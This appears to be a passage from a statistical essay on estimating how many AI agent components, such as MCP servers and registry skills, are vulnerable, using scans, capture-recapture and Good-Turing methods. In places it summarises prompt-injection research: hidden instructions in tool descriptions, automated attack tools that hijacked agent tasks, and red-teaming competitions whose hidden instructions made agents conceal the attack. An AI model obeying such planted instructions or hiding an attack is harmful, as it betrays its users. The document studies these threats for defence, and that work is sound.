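| Flaw confirmed on a live server | Padilla | 68 vulnerabilities from tests of 414 servers |
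| Flaw confirmed on a live server | Zhou and colleagues | All 119 testable OAuth servers |
| Missing safeguard | Padilla | No OAuth on 91.8% of 414 servers |
| Missing safeguard | Zhou and colleagues | No authentication on 40.55% of 7,973 servers |
| Pattern in text | Kapner and colleagues | 15.4% of 2,660 set-ups |
| Pattern in text | Kraishan | 11.1% of 14,353 servers |
| Pattern in text | *MCP-in-SoS* | 86.0% of 222 servers |

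The live tests usually stopped short of a complete attack. Zhou and colleagues did not take over real users' accounts, and Padilla inferred one flaw from a reply that took 11.9 seconds instead of 0.3. Readers can't convert Padilla's count of 68 into a percentage of servers, because one server can have several vulnerabilities and several servers can run the same flawed package.

The percentages in the table measure different things. A server that gives out public train times may not need a login, but it would still count as lacking a safeguard. A risky line of code may be somewhere no attacker can reach. The 86.0% from *MCP-in-SoS* is more than 300 times the 0.27% implied by Sun and colleagues' exploits, although both concern open-source MCP servers. Averaging the two would give about 43%, which would not estimate how common either problem is.

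Even results with the same label can be incompatible. Kraishan searched 14,353 servers for "tool poisoning", meaning hidden instructions to the model in a tool's description, and found none. Padilla's program reported "tool poisoning" on 47 of 414 servers, or 11%. Padilla's category also covers tools whose definitions change during a session, and Padilla warns that these category counts are estimates that may change. Kraishan's search patterns would miss disguised instructions.

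A combined estimate would require applying the same definition of the weakness to every population and knowing the size of each population without double counting. The same project can appear as a repository, a registry entry and several live servers, and nobody has published how much these populations overlap.

### From listings to users

Most of these studies count each repository or server once, however many people use it, so their rates can be far from the rate per installation, as in the earlier example of a registry with 100 skills. The rate per installation is the vulnerable share of listings times the average number of installations of a vulnerable listing, divided by the average for all listings. If 10% of listings are vulnerable, and vulnerable listings average 20 installations while all listings average 100, then 10% × 20 / 100 = 2% of installations are vulnerable.

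Downloads are also uneven in real registries. In June 2026, according to Xiong and Zhang, the top 10% of skills on ClawHub had received 46.93% of all downloads and the top 1% had received 21.36%, while the bottom half had received 18.79%. If 10% of ClawHub's skills were vulnerable, they would account for 47% of downloads if they were the most popular 10%, but only about 4% if they were typical of the bottom half. *SkVM* (2026) reports that 89% of the 89,280 skills on skills.sh had fewer than 86 downloads, while a few had between ten thousand and a million.

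The evidence suggests that popular components are only somewhat safer. In *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), a scanner flagged 35.2% of skills from repositories with more than 100 stars (GitHub's bookmarks) and 46.1% of those from less popular ones. Kraishan found high-severity patterns in 7.5% of the most-starred tenth of MCP servers, but the rate did not fall steadily with popularity. It peaked at 18.6% in the second-lowest tenth. If people used MCP servers as unevenly as they download ClawHub skills, and the most-starred tenth were also the most used, weighting by use would lower Kraishan's rate from 11.1% to just under 10%.

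Good data on use are scarce. Xiong and Zhang treat downloads as a measure of attention rather than active use, and they left ClawHub's installation counters, which undercount, out of part of their analysis. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) could match only 3,854 of 19,388 MCP servers to download data. Those data count another download each time someone sets up the same server on a new virtual machine, but they omit remote servers and the ready-made connectors in chatbots. Where download counts are good enough, researchers can sample skills for manual review with probability proportional to downloads. The share of sampled skills that are vulnerable then directly estimates the share of downloads that are of vulnerable skills, and reviewers spend less time on skills that few people use.

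### Rating chosen products

In a purposive sample, the researchers choose which systems to examine. The security company Adversa AI led one such project, the AI Risk Quadrant (AIRQ). *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security* (June 2026) scores 100 agent products in ten classes on how exposed they are, how much damage an attacker could do through them, and how well their defences work.

The scores are based on public evidence, such as vendors' documents and published vulnerabilities, and Adversa AI's *Attack Surface × Blast Radius × Defense Controls* specifies that they apply to the default configuration. Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* reports that 98% of the products combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to send information out. This combination could let an attacker who can steer the agent steal data,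 but AIRQ did not include attacks on the products to check this.

The 11% in the headline is the share of products with both a large attack surface and strong defences. A well-defended product with a small attack surface would fall outside that share, so a product outside the 11% is not necessarily poorly defended. Help Net Security also reports that 83% of claimed defences lack independent verification. Verification here means evidence from public sources, so a defence described only in confidential documents would count as unverified even if it worked well.

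The rating may be useful to someone choosing between these products, and Adversa AI's *The AI risk quadrant for agents* describes it as a tool first and a report second. But the 11% figure comes from 100 chosen products, so it is not an estimate for all agents, and it does not weight products by their number of users. Scores also depend on the customer's settings, and could vary more between builds on the same platform than between entire classes of agent.

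### Checking volunteers against a public scan

A public scan can also show how volunteers' results differ from the wider population, for the components that both cover. Suppose researchers scan every skill in a registry, and volunteers separately scan the skills on their own machines. The researchers can look up their own result for each skill that a volunteer has installed. Here is a hypothetical example:

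| What is counted | Whose scanner | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All skills in the registry | Researchers' | 8% |
| All downloads from the registry | Researchers' | 6% |
| Volunteers' installations | Researchers' | 4% |
| The same installations | Volunteers' | 9% |

The volunteers' 9% is close to the registry's 8% only because three differences nearly cancel out. The drop from 8% to 6% comes from counting downloads instead of listings. The drop from 6% to 4% suggests that volunteers install fewer flagged skills than other people do. The 4% and 9% figures cover the same installations, so the rise must come from the scanners, their thresholds, or changes to the skills between the two scans, rather than from selection.

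The second drop also gives an estimate of the selection ratio. The odds are 4/96 among volunteers and 6/94 among all downloads, so the ratio is about 0.65. An analyst could use this instead of guessing a range such as one third to three, if downloads reasonably reflect what people have installed and flagged skills reasonably reflect vulnerable ones.

The comparison has to match exact versions as well as names. Kraishan found that 41% of MCP servers with more than one version had changed their description or destination while keeping the same identifiers, and 4% had redirected users to a different host. Private skills and local settings have no public results, so applying the 0.65 to them would be an assumption.

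## Can overlap between lists reveal what none of them contains?

Suppose two groups report vulnerable skills in a registry without knowing of each other's work. If most skills on one list are also on the other, the groups have probably found most of the vulnerable skills that exist. If hardly any are, there are probably many more that neither group has found. Capture-recapture uses this overlap to estimate a population's size. It seems to suit voluntary reports because it requires neither a list of all agents nor data from people who stayed silent.

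The method comes from wildlife biology. *The Undiscovered* (Geer, 2015), a column on security measurement, explains it with frogs. A biologist catches 41 frogs in a pond, bands them and lets them go. A week later the biologist catches 62 frogs, 6 of them banded. About a tenth of the second catch is banded, so the 41 banded frogs are probably about a tenth of the pond's population, which makes roughly 424 frogs (41 × 62 / 6).

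### Two lists

Suppose shared scans have identified 300 vulnerable skills, public disclosures have identified 200, and 30 skills are on both lists. The shared scans then include 15% of the disclosed skills (30 / 200). If disclosed skills are as likely as any other vulnerable skill to be in the shared scans, the scans also include 15% of all vulnerable skills, and the total is 300 / 0.15 = 2,000.

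In symbols, if the lists have *n*₁ and *n*₂ members and share *m*, then *m*/*n*₂ should be about equal to *n*₁/*N*, and solving for *N* gives the Lincoln-Petersen estimator:

*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

This tends to be too high when the overlap is small, and it has no finite value when the overlap is zero. A version by the statistician Douglas Chapman reduces the problem:

*N* = (*n*₁ + 1) × (*n*₂ + 1) / (*m* + 1) − 1

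For the skills it gives 301 × 201 / 31 − 1, or about 1,951. For the frogs it gives 377.

The usual 95% interval for the skills is wide, from about 1,360 to 2,540, because the estimate depends heavily on the 30 shared skills. With 28 in common instead of 30, the Lincoln-Petersen estimate would rise from 2,000 to 2,143. In medicine, *Using the capture-recapture method to estimate the human immunodeficiency virus-positive population* likewise attributes its wide intervals to the low overlap between its three sources of patient data.

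### What the estimate assumes

*Drug-Induced Acute Kidney Injury*, a French study that combined hospital records with reports of drug side effects, gives the conditions for using the method. Every case must be real, and both sources must define a case the same way. The population must be closed, meaning nobody joins or leaves between the two lists. The researchers must match the lists correctly. The sources must be independent, and every case must have the same chance of capture.

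The table illustrates the first three conditions with the same lists of 300 and 200. In each row, one condition fails.

| Problem | Correct counts | Correct estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 of the scanned skills and 50 of the disclosed ones, none on both lists, are not vulnerable | 200 and 150, with 30 on both | 1,000 |
| Ten more skills are on both lists but under different names | 300 and 200, with 40 on both | 1,500 |
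| Half of the scanned skills left the registry before anyone compiled the disclosures | 150 and 200, with 30 on both | 1,000 |
| Ten of the matches pair different skills with the same name | 300 and 200, with 20 on both | 3,000 |

The first three problems make the estimate of 2,000 too high, and all three are likely with agents. Scanners raise many false alarms, attackers re-upload the same malicious skill under new names, and two fifths of Padilla's servers were unreachable after three days. Matching also requires knowing who reported what, so a database with one record per event, such as *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), would have to keep every source for each record.

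### When the lists are not independent

Even with perfect data, the estimate depends on whether being on one list changes the odds of being on the other. The two lists contain 470 different skills: 30 on both, 270 only in scans and 170 only in disclosures. Call the number on neither list *x*. The odds ratio between the lists is

odds ratio = (30 × *x*) / (270 × 170)

which means that *x* = 1,530 × the odds ratio. If the lists are independent, the odds ratio is 1, so 1,530 skills are missing and the total is 2,000. If the odds ratio is 3, perhaps because both groups look at popular skills, 4,590 skills are missing and the total is 5,060. If it is one third, 510 are missing and the total is 980.

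The two lists can't show which of these is right, because calculating the odds ratio requires *x*, the number the method is supposed to find. All three totals fit the observed 30, 270 and 170 perfectly. Longer lists would narrow the confidence interval around each total but wouldn't help anyone choose between the totals.

One list can influence the other directly, for example if a disclosure prompts people to scan. But lists can also be dependent because some vulnerabilities are easier to find than others. If there were 2,000 vulnerable skills, half with flawed code and half with flawed instructions, and each scanner found 50% of the kind it is good at and 5% of the other kind, each would find 550 skills.

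- If both scanners are good at code, they share about 252 skills, and the estimate is about 1,200.
- If one is good at code and the other at instructions, they share 50 skills, and the estimate is 6,050.

In this example, neither scanner affects the other or raises false alarms. Bhuyan and Chatterjee (2022) point out in *Estimating Prevalence of Post-war Health Disorders Using Capture-recapture Data* that direct influence and differences between individuals are hard to tell apart because both change the overlap.

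Recorded characteristics can help because they let the analyst apply the formula to each type of flaw separately. In the second case, the scanner that is good at code finds 500 of the skills with flawed code, the other finds 50, and 25 appear on both lists. The formula gives 500 × 50 / 25 = 1,000, which is correct, and the same calculation works for flawed instructions. *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* (2021) develops a more general form of this adjustment. Like the weighting of volunteers, the adjustment works only if the analyst has recorded the characteristics that matter.

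### What a third list adds

An analyst with a third list can measure the odds ratio between the first two for some of the skills. Suppose a security firm independently reviews skills by hand and finds 180 vulnerable ones.

| | On both other lists | Only in scans | Only in disclosures | On neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the firm's review | 10 | 30 | 20 | 120 |
| Not in the firm's review | 20 | 240 | 150 | Unknown |

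The top row is complete. Among the skills that the firm found, the odds ratio between scans and disclosures is (10 × 120) / (30 × 20) = 2. If it is also 2 among the skills that the firm did not find, the number of skills on none of the lists is 2 × 240 × 150 / 20 = 3,600. Adding the 590 known skills gives a total of 4,190.

Statisticians usually do this with a log-linear model, which writes the logarithm of the expected count in each cell as a sum of terms. With three lists, the model has a constant, a term for each list, an interaction for each pair of lists and a three-way interaction. That makes eight terms, but only seven cells have counts, so the analyst has to fix at least one term. Analysts usually set the three-way interaction to zero, which is the same as assuming that the odds ratio of 2 also holds in the bottom row.

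This assumption cannot be tested with the data. The total would be 2,390 if the odds ratio in the bottom row were 1, and 7,790 if it were 4. A fourth list would not solve this, because there would then be 16 terms to estimate from only 15 counts.

Models that fit the observed counts identically can give arbitrarily different totals, so choosing the model that fits best, as analysts often do, is not enough. Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021) explain this in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, using four lists of civilians killed in the Kosovo war in 1999. Three lists came from interviews with refugees and one from exhumations, and together they named 4,400 people.

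Setting the four-way interaction to zero gives an estimate of 16,941 deaths. Assuming instead that two of the interview lists were independent gives 9,691. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues prefer the second assumption because the two organisations worked separately and covered similar areas. They also tested this assumption and found that the estimate would be 12,942 if being on one of these lists raised the odds of being on the other by a factor of about 1.4. They advise publishing no estimate when nobody can justify an assumption for the data at hand.

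### Chao's lower bound

The statistician Anne Chao took a different approach in 1987 and looked for a minimum. Chao and Colwell (2017), in *Thirty years of progeny from Chao's inequality*, review the method, which ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey missed. It uses only the number of members on exactly one list, *Q*₁, and the number on exactly two, *Q*₂. With *T* lists, the number on none of them is at least about

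[(*T* − 1) / *T*] × *Q*₁² / (2 × *Q*₂)

In the three-list example, *Q*₁ is 240 + 150 + 120 = 510 and *Q*₂ is 20 + 30 + 20 = 70. The calculation has an intuitive version related to Good-Turing estimation.

1. A fourth list like the others would be expected to contain about *Q*₁/*T* = 170 skills that nobody had found before.
2. The average chance that a given list contains a skill, for skills found exactly once, is about 2 × *Q*₂ / [(*T* − 1) × *Q*₁] = 140 / 1,020, or 13.7%.
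3. Skills that nobody has found are presumably no easier to find than those found once, so a fourth list would contain at most 13.7% of them.
4. If 170 is at most 13.7% of the missing skills, there are at least 170 / 0.137, or about 1,240. Adding the 590 known skills gives at least 1,830.

Some skills can be much easier to find than others. If the hard-to-find skills are all about equally hard to find, the bound is close to the true number. Otherwise, it tends to be too low. But Chao and Colwell's model assumes that the lists are independent and that any given skill has the same chance of being on each list. If being on one list makes a skill less likely to be on another, or if the lists differ greatly in size, the result can be higher than the true number and is no longer a lower bound. Skills listed by mistake can have the same effect.

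### Three scanners on one registry

The ClawHub data that Koc and colleagues published in June 2026 show what happens when these conditions fail. Of the 67,453 skills in the registry, VirusTotal flagged 5,225, a static scanner flagged 4,434 and SkillSpector flagged 32,856. At least one scanner flagged 35,600 skills. Of these, 81.9% were flagged by just one scanner, 468 skills were flagged by all three, and the rest were flagged by two.

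| Flagged by | Skills |
|---|---|
| VirusTotal only | 1,821 |
| Static scanner only | 805 |
| SkillSpector only | 26,527 |
| VirusTotal and static scanner | 118 |
| VirusTotal and SkillSpector | 2,818 |
| Static scanner and SkillSpector | 3,043 |
| All three | 468 |
| None | 31,853 |

Koc and colleagues deliberately make no claim about prevalence. Someone who treated the scanners as three lists of vulnerable skills would get these estimates:

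| Method | Estimated vulnerable skills | Share of the registry |
|---|---|---|
| Lincoln-Petersen, VirusTotal and static scanner | 39,535 | 59% |
| Lincoln-Petersen, static scanner and SkillSpector | 41,493 | 62% |
| Lincoln-Petersen, VirusTotal and SkillSpector | 52,244 | 77% |
| Log-linear model without a three-way interaction | 53,585 | 79% |
| Chao's lower bound | 82,982 | 123% |

The last figure is impossible, since it would require 47,382 vulnerable skills among the 31,853 that no scanner flagged. It is too high partly because SkillSpector flagged almost half of the registry, while each of the other scanners flagged less than 8%. Lists of such unequal size would make Chao's formula overstate the number of missed skills by a factor of about 2.7, even if the scanners were independent and every skill in the registry were vulnerable.

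The other estimates are possible but no more credible. To see why, suppose two scanners flag skills in a registry of *R* skills entirely at random. If they flag *n*₁ and *n*₂ skills, chance alone predicts an overlap of *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *R*. Putting this into the Lincoln-Petersen formula gives

*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / (*n*₁ × *n*₂ / *R*) = *R*

If two lists overlap only as much as chance predicts, the estimated number of vulnerable skills is roughly the size of the whole registry, *R*, even if none of the skills is vulnerable. More generally, if the overlap is *k* times what chance predicts, the estimate is *R*/*k*. VirusTotal and the static scanner share 586 skills, about 1.7 times the 343 that chance predicts, so the estimate is 67,453 × 343/586, or about 39,500.

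The method requires the scanners to be independent of each other, but only among skills that are truly vulnerable. Suppose two scanners never raised false alarms and missed vulnerable skills independently of each other. If 1% of the registry were vulnerable, all of their flags would fall within that 1%, and their overlap would be 100 times the level expected by chance across the whole registry. If 10% were vulnerable, it would be 10 times that level. The three pairs of ClawHub scanners overlap at only 1.3 to 1.7 times the chance level.

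False positives are one explanation, since harmless skills that one scanner flags by mistake will mostly be missing from the other's list. Removing them changes the result a lot. The registry's final review judged 206 skills malicious. According to Koc and colleagues' percentages, VirusTotal had flagged 150 of these, the static scanner 26, and at least one of them 154, so both had flagged 22. The formula then gives 150 × 26 / 22 = 177, which is fairly close to 206. This is only a weak test, because the review used the scanners' results.

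The scanners also inspect different things, as in the example of flawed code and flawed instructions. VirusTotal looks for malware, while SkillSpector looks mainly for excessive permissions and unclear disclosure. Only about 10% of the skills in the published data include code files, so an antivirus engine has little to detect in most of them. VirusTotal is very unlikely to flag an overbroad permission, so the absence of these permissions from its list is almost no help in estimating how many exist.

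There is little reason to use capture-recapture on a public registry, because the number of skills is known and reviewers can check a random sample of the unflagged ones by hand. The method is more useful for private set-ups, where no list of the population exists.

### The dispute among epidemiologists

Epidemiologists have argued for decades over whether the method works for people. In *Recapture or Precapture?*, Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014) tried to estimate how many people in England used opiates or crack cocaine in 2009–10. Records of drug treatment, arrests for possession and probation contained 192,551 people. Four models fitted the overlaps between these records perfectly:

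| Assumption | Estimated users |
|---|---|
| Treatment and probation are independent among people not arrested | 288,000 |
| Arrest and probation are independent among people not in treatment | 373,200 |
| Treatment and arrest are independent among people not on probation | 404,000 |
| No three-way interaction | 927,000 |

The usual rule selects the last model, whose estimate is more than three times the published one. That estimate would mean that 2.7% of people aged 15 to 64 used these drugs, which experts considered infeasible. With prison records added as a fourth list, the best-fitting model gave an even less plausible estimate of 1,614,000.

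Jones and colleagues blame part of the problem on referrals. Police may send an arrested drug user to treatment, so the same person appears on both the police and treatment lists despite being found only once. Jones and colleagues call such people "precaptured" and compare this to netting some fish, keeping a few aside and counting them again in the second catch. Similarly, Papoz and colleagues noted in 1996 that lists of doctors' patients and lists of people with prescriptions naturally overlap, because doctors write the prescriptions.

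Referrals between lists of vulnerable skills are probably common too. For example, a researcher discloses a malicious skill, a scanner company adds a rule to detect it, and the skill then appears in users' scans. Suppose that 15 of the 30 shared skills in the first example were in the scans only for this reason. Without those 15, the scans would contain 285 skills, 15 of them also disclosed, and the estimate would be 285 × 200 / 15 = 3,800 instead of 2,000.

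With three lists, the estimate can be too high or too low. Jones and colleagues simulated two populations of 200,000 people each, with different referral patterns. The standard model estimated 173,800 for one and 306,500 for the other, and neither 95% interval came close to the true number. The statistician Richard Cormack had already called the assumption of no highest-order interaction an "act of faith".

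Defenders reply that the alternatives may be worse. *Problem drug use prevalence estimation revisited* explains that surveys seriously undercount rare and stigmatised groups, so researchers turn to indirect methods. A raw count can also be far too low. In *Two-Source Capture-Recapture Method to Estimate the Incidence of Acute Flaccid Paralysis*, researchers in Italy estimated that routine telephone surveillance had found only 14% of cases of a rare form of paralysis in children. Even a rough correction may be more useful than treating the known cases as the total.

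Researchers can also model referrals directly. Jones and colleagues included the actual referral path in a model of their second simulated population, and it estimated 199,800 people, which was almost exactly right. But they knew the path because they had created it. For real data, they recommend choosing sources that don't refer cases to each other, or recording who referred whom and when, so that analysts can remove referred cases before calculating the overlap.

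Another option is to report a range, as with Manski's bounds. In *Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys*, Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues (2020) set limits on the odds ratio between lists and find all the population sizes that fit them, applying the method to people who inject drugs in Brussels. In the two-list example with skills, an odds ratio between one third and three gives a range of 980 to 5,060, before allowing for sampling error. Good reasons to think the lists were positively dependent would narrow the range to 2,000 to 5,060.

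Published capture-recapture studies don't always show that their authors checked the method's assumptions. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* reviews nine such studies. For one on malaria deaths, it lists checks of the case definition, the independence of the sources and whether cases had equal chances of capture, but it lists no checks for another on hantavirus.

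### Software inspection and rediscovery

Software engineers have used the method since the early 1990s to estimate how many defects remain after an inspection, treating each inspector's list of defects as one capture. According to *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), Eick and colleagues applied it to 13 reviews of requirements and designs, but nobody knew the true number of defects. Scott Vander Wiel and Lawrence Votta therefore tested the method on simulated reviews in 1993, varying how skilled the reviewers were and how hard the defects were to find. They recommended grouping defects that are about equally easy to find and estimating each group separately. Each group has to be large enough that reviewers find some of the same defects.

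Inspections have an advantage over voluntary reports because a manager can assign several people to examine the same document and forbid them to compare notes. Geer proposed a similar approach for security, in which three or more independent teams try to break into the same system. A company could do this with an agent product, but the result would apply only to that product and the kinds of flaws the teams know how to find.

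Geer wanted to answer the security expert Bruce Schneier's question of whether vulnerabilities are sparse or dense. Fixing one vulnerability makes a program noticeably safer if it has only six, but makes almost no difference if it has six thousand.

The Lincoln-Petersen estimate depends on how often people rediscover each other's findings. In the two-list example, 15% of the disclosed skills were also in the scans, so the estimate is the 300 scanned skills divided by 0.15, or 2,000. A rediscovery rate of 5% would give 6,000. But rediscovery may be rare either because there are many vulnerabilities or because people search in different ways.

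Differences in search methods can distort estimates based on overlap. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) compared reviews by language models with the findings of Snyk's static scanner. In one configuration, Claude Opus 4.6 reported all of the SQL injection and command injection flaws that the scanner reported, but none of the insecure transport flaws. Someone using this overlap to estimate the total would conclude that nearly all injection flaws were known, and would get no finite estimate for insecure transport flaws. The comparison measures only agreement with Snyk's scanner, so it does not show which findings were correct.

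Geer also describes a method that needs no overlap. Suppose a biologist removes 78 frogs from a pond in one hunt and 57 in a second hunt of the same length, a drop of 27%. If each hunt takes the same share of the frogs present, that share is 27%, so the pond originally held about 290. Geer suggests treating each patch as the removal of a flaw. A steady flow of patches would then suggest that flaws are too numerous to run out. The method requires constant effort, though, and better tools, such as those AI has recently given reviewers, will also raise the number of flaws found.

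### Uses on AI agents

The most thorough test on agents, *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026), counts actions instead of vulnerabilities. Theodoro replayed recorded agent sessions and kept a separate ledger that gave the true number of actions. Two sets of logs recorded the actions as they happened, and a third record showed the final state of the environment, such as which files had changed. In the main experiment, Theodoro cut off both sets of logs for 15 to 45 seconds by shutting down the relays that carried them. On average, 6.8% of actions then appeared in none of the three records.

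The main estimate compared two lists, the actions recorded in either set of logs and the actions visible in the final state. Its 95% interval contained the true number in 269 of 277 runs. Theodoro had excluded another 23 runs for technical faults, and if all of these counted as failures, the result would be 269 of 300. When the calculation used only the two sets of logs, its interval contained the true number in 10 of the 277 runs, and the estimate was 54 actions too low on average. The same outage had removed the same actions from both sets, so they agreed closely and looked almost complete.

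The study also shows that a bad estimate can look like a good one. In simulations, Theodoro made the logs lose 20% more of the actions that the final state could not show. The interval then contained the true number only 18.7% of the time, although it was barely wider than before. How the program matched actions was just as important. On one set of tasks, the interval contained the true number 94.6% of the time when the program used exact identifiers, but 40.1% of the time when it matched actions by what they did.

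Theodoro cites two other recent uses involving AI. One estimates how complete a language model's security audit of a web application is by treating each of several ways of examining the code as a capture. The other uses the overlap between AI judges to estimate how many label errors a dataset contains, but its intervals were too wide to be more useful than a simple count. None of these studies estimates how many agents are vulnerable or how many incidents occur.

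Theodoro concludes that users have to check the conditions by examining how the logs work, because the estimate doesn't show whether the conditions are met. An engineer designing a logging system can make sure one record doesn't depend on the same relay as the others. Volunteers' reports are harder to keep independent, since researchers read each other's disclosures and many users run the same scanner.

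## How much risk lies in failures no one has reported?

Capture-recapture needs at least two lists. An analyst with only one can still learn something about what is missing from it if the list records how many times each type of failure occurred.

The share of systems that are vulnerable, the number of types of failure that exist, and the chance that the next user encounters an unreported type are three different quantities. Suppose every agent contains the same thousand unreported flaws, and each flaw affects one user in a million. Then 100% of agents are vulnerable and a thousand types of failure are unreported, but the next user has only about a 0.1% chance of encountering any of them. If there is instead only one unreported flaw and it affects one user in ten, the chance is 10%.

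### Types that appear only once

Statisticians call the probability that the next report describes a new type the missing mass. I. J. Good published an estimate of it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing:

missing mass ≈ number of types reported exactly once / number of reports

Suppose 200 reports describe 60 types of failure. Thirty types appear once, 10 appear twice, and the other 20 account for the remaining 150 reports. The Good-Turing estimate is 30/200, or 15%.

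This works because each report can be compared with the other 199 as if it had arrived last. For 30 of the 200 reports, none of the others is of the same type, so 15% would have been new if they had arrived last. That figure applies to the 200th report, and the 201st is slightly less likely to be new. The estimate is therefore a little too high on average, by at most 1/*N* for *N* reports, or half a percentage point here.

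Any single estimate can be off by much more. The usual approximation gives a 95% interval of about 8% to 22%. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which applies the method to factual errors, quotes a guarantee that holds however common or rare the types are. With probability at least 1 − *γ*, the error is no more than

1/*N* + 2.42 × √(ln(4/*γ*)/*N*)

With 200 reports and 95% certainty, the margin is 36 percentage points, so the missing mass could be as high as 51%. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 10,300 reports.

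The 15% is also a share of reports, not of users. If the 200 reports came from 10,000 users, each of whom would have reported any failure they met, the chance that the next user meets a new type of failure is about 30/10,000, or 0.3%. Calculating this chance requires the number of users as well as the reports.

### How many types are missing?

Chao's lower bound has a version for a single list, known as Chao1. If *f*₁ types appear once and *f*₂ appear twice, the number of unreported types is at least about

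[(*N* − 1) / *N*] × *f*₁² / (2 × *f*₂)

In the example this is 0.995 × 900 / 20, or about 45, so there are at least 105 types in total. As with several lists, this estimate is a minimum because unreported types are presumably no more common than those reported once.

There could be far more unreported types of failure. The missing mass of 15% could consist of 15,000 types with a frequency of 0.001% each, and 200 reports would look much the same. Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2016) point out in *Estimating the number of unseen species* that statistical models for the total number of types assume every type has at least some known minimum frequency, and nobody knows such a minimum for agent failures.

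Forecasting how many new types will turn up soon is easier. In the early 1940s, the naturalist Corbet spent two years trapping butterflies in Malaya and caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times and so on. Good and Toulmin's formula alternately adds and subtracts these counts (118 − 74 + 44 − …) and predicts 75 new species in another two years of trapping. The Chao1 estimator gives a lower bound of 94 for the number of species Corbet had missed.

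That simple formula is reliable only if the future sample is no larger than the past one. Orlitsky and colleagues proved that an improved version can handle a future sample several times as large. But the largest ratio of future to past reports it can handle grows only with the logarithm of the number of past reports, and no other method can do much better. Squaring the number of past reports would roughly double that ratio.

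### Automated software testing

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies these estimates to fuzzers, programs that feed many randomly altered inputs to software to make it crash. Each distinct path through the code counts as a type. In one test on an image library, the fuzzer had tried 63.6 million inputs after 12 hours and found 4,944 paths, including 447 that had each been followed by only one input. The chance that the next input would follow a new path was therefore about 7 in a million. No input had caused a crash, so any that did would count as a new type. That made 7 in a million an estimated upper limit on the chance that the next input would expose a vulnerability. After 24 hours the figure was below 1 in a million.

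Böhme notes that such claims cover only the inputs that this fuzzer can generate. The fuzzer also uses earlier results to choose later inputs, while the formulas assume independent draws. That may be why the Chao1 estimate fell from about 6,370 paths after 12 hours to 5,408 after a week, by which time the fuzzer had found 5,392. The first estimate, meant as a lower bound, was probably too high. Still, in Böhme's tests on six programs, the estimates became more accurate as the fuzzer ran longer.

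### A bound for users

Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability*, use the same ratio to help developers decide whether software is ready for release. Their inputs come from people, since each report from a beta tester counts as one draw from the population of users. They argue that the ratio is an upper bound on the chance that a user meets an undiscovered defect:

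1. Imagine that some defects come from a reservoir of endless different defects, each so rare that nobody would ever report it twice.
2. Any defect with two or more reports must come from outside the reservoir. The most likely explanation for all the others is that they come from inside it.
3. The reservoir's most likely share of all encounters is then the number of defects reported once divided by the number of reports.
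4. Some of those defects are really ordinary ones that happened to turn up once. Counting them as part of the reservoir makes the estimate too high.

They tested this on a simulated program with 20 equally common defects.

| Reports | Average estimate | Average true chance | Samples in which the estimate was at least the true chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 29.28% | 27.66% | 53% |
| 50 | 8.09% | 7.65% | 57% |
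| 100 | 0.63% | 0.59% | 89% |
| 200 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 100% |
| 400 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 100% |

The average estimate is never below the average true chance, but this gives little protection to a developer with one sample. With 25 reports, the estimate was too low in 47% of samples. The 89% for 100 reports overstates the estimate's reliability, because in about 89% of those samples the testers had already found all 20 defects and the estimate could not be too low. When one defect was still missing, the true chance was 5%. The estimate would have reached 5% only if five defects had a single report each, and the average was 0.6. So in nearly every sample of 100 reports where a defect was still missing, the "upper bound" was too low. A developer who needs a real upper bound has to add a margin for sampling error, as Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas also suggest.

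They argue that the bound also covers defects hidden behind other defects, since users can reach a hidden defect only by getting past the first one. But the estimate applies to the software as it stands, and a repair can change it. If a crash on the sign-in screen accounts for 60 of the 200 reports, it adds nothing to the 15%, but once the developer fixes it, the users it had stopped may meet defects that nobody could have reported before.

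### Why voluntary reports about agents do not fit

The user-facing bound requires every report to record a genuine encounter, so that the number of reports reflects how many users encountered each defect. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas used simulated data because public defect archives don't meet this condition. Filing a report takes effort, and most archives contain one report per defect, no matter how many people encountered it. An archive that spans many releases also mixes several populations.

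Agent databases that merge duplicates have the same problem. If a database turns the 200 reports into 60 entries, one for each type, every type appears once and the estimate rises from 15% to 100%. Duplicate reports of one incident lower the estimate. If five people submit the same news story about a rare failure, that failure no longer counts as a type reported once, and the record looks more complete than it is.

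Even with perfect counts, the 15% would apply only to people like those who report. Suppose those who report are mostly developers with coding agents, and another group of users has just as many failures but never reports any. If 40% of the second group's failures are of unreported types, the figure for both groups together is 27.5%, but the reports contain no information about that 40%.

Attackers are a bigger difficulty because they look for rare failures rather than running into them by chance. A flaw that appears once in a million ordinary runs adds almost nothing to the missing mass, but an attacker who finds it can try to trigger it in every agent within reach. A missing mass of 0.01% could therefore be correct for accidents but useless for predicting attacks.

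The result also depends on what counts as one type. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes a study of two automated attack tools. One found 7,132 working attacks against a small model, and the other 4,282. The researchers then retrained the model on each collection separately and tested it against new attacks. In the worst case, attackers hijacked 19 of 40 tasks when the model had been trained on the larger collection, but only 11 when it had been trained on the smaller one. The researchers think both collections consisted largely of rewordings of a few attacks. This was a small test, but the same pattern appeared in three of the study's four comparisons.

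### Volunteers who attack on purpose

Public red-teaming competitions, in which volunteers try to make AI systems misbehave, produce far more data than incident reports do. The security company Gray Swan ran one on agents in March and April 2025, with the UK AI Security Institute as a sponsor. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports the results. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) covers a successor that tested only instructions hidden in material the agent reads. It also required the agent's reply to conceal the attack.

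| | 2025 competition | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
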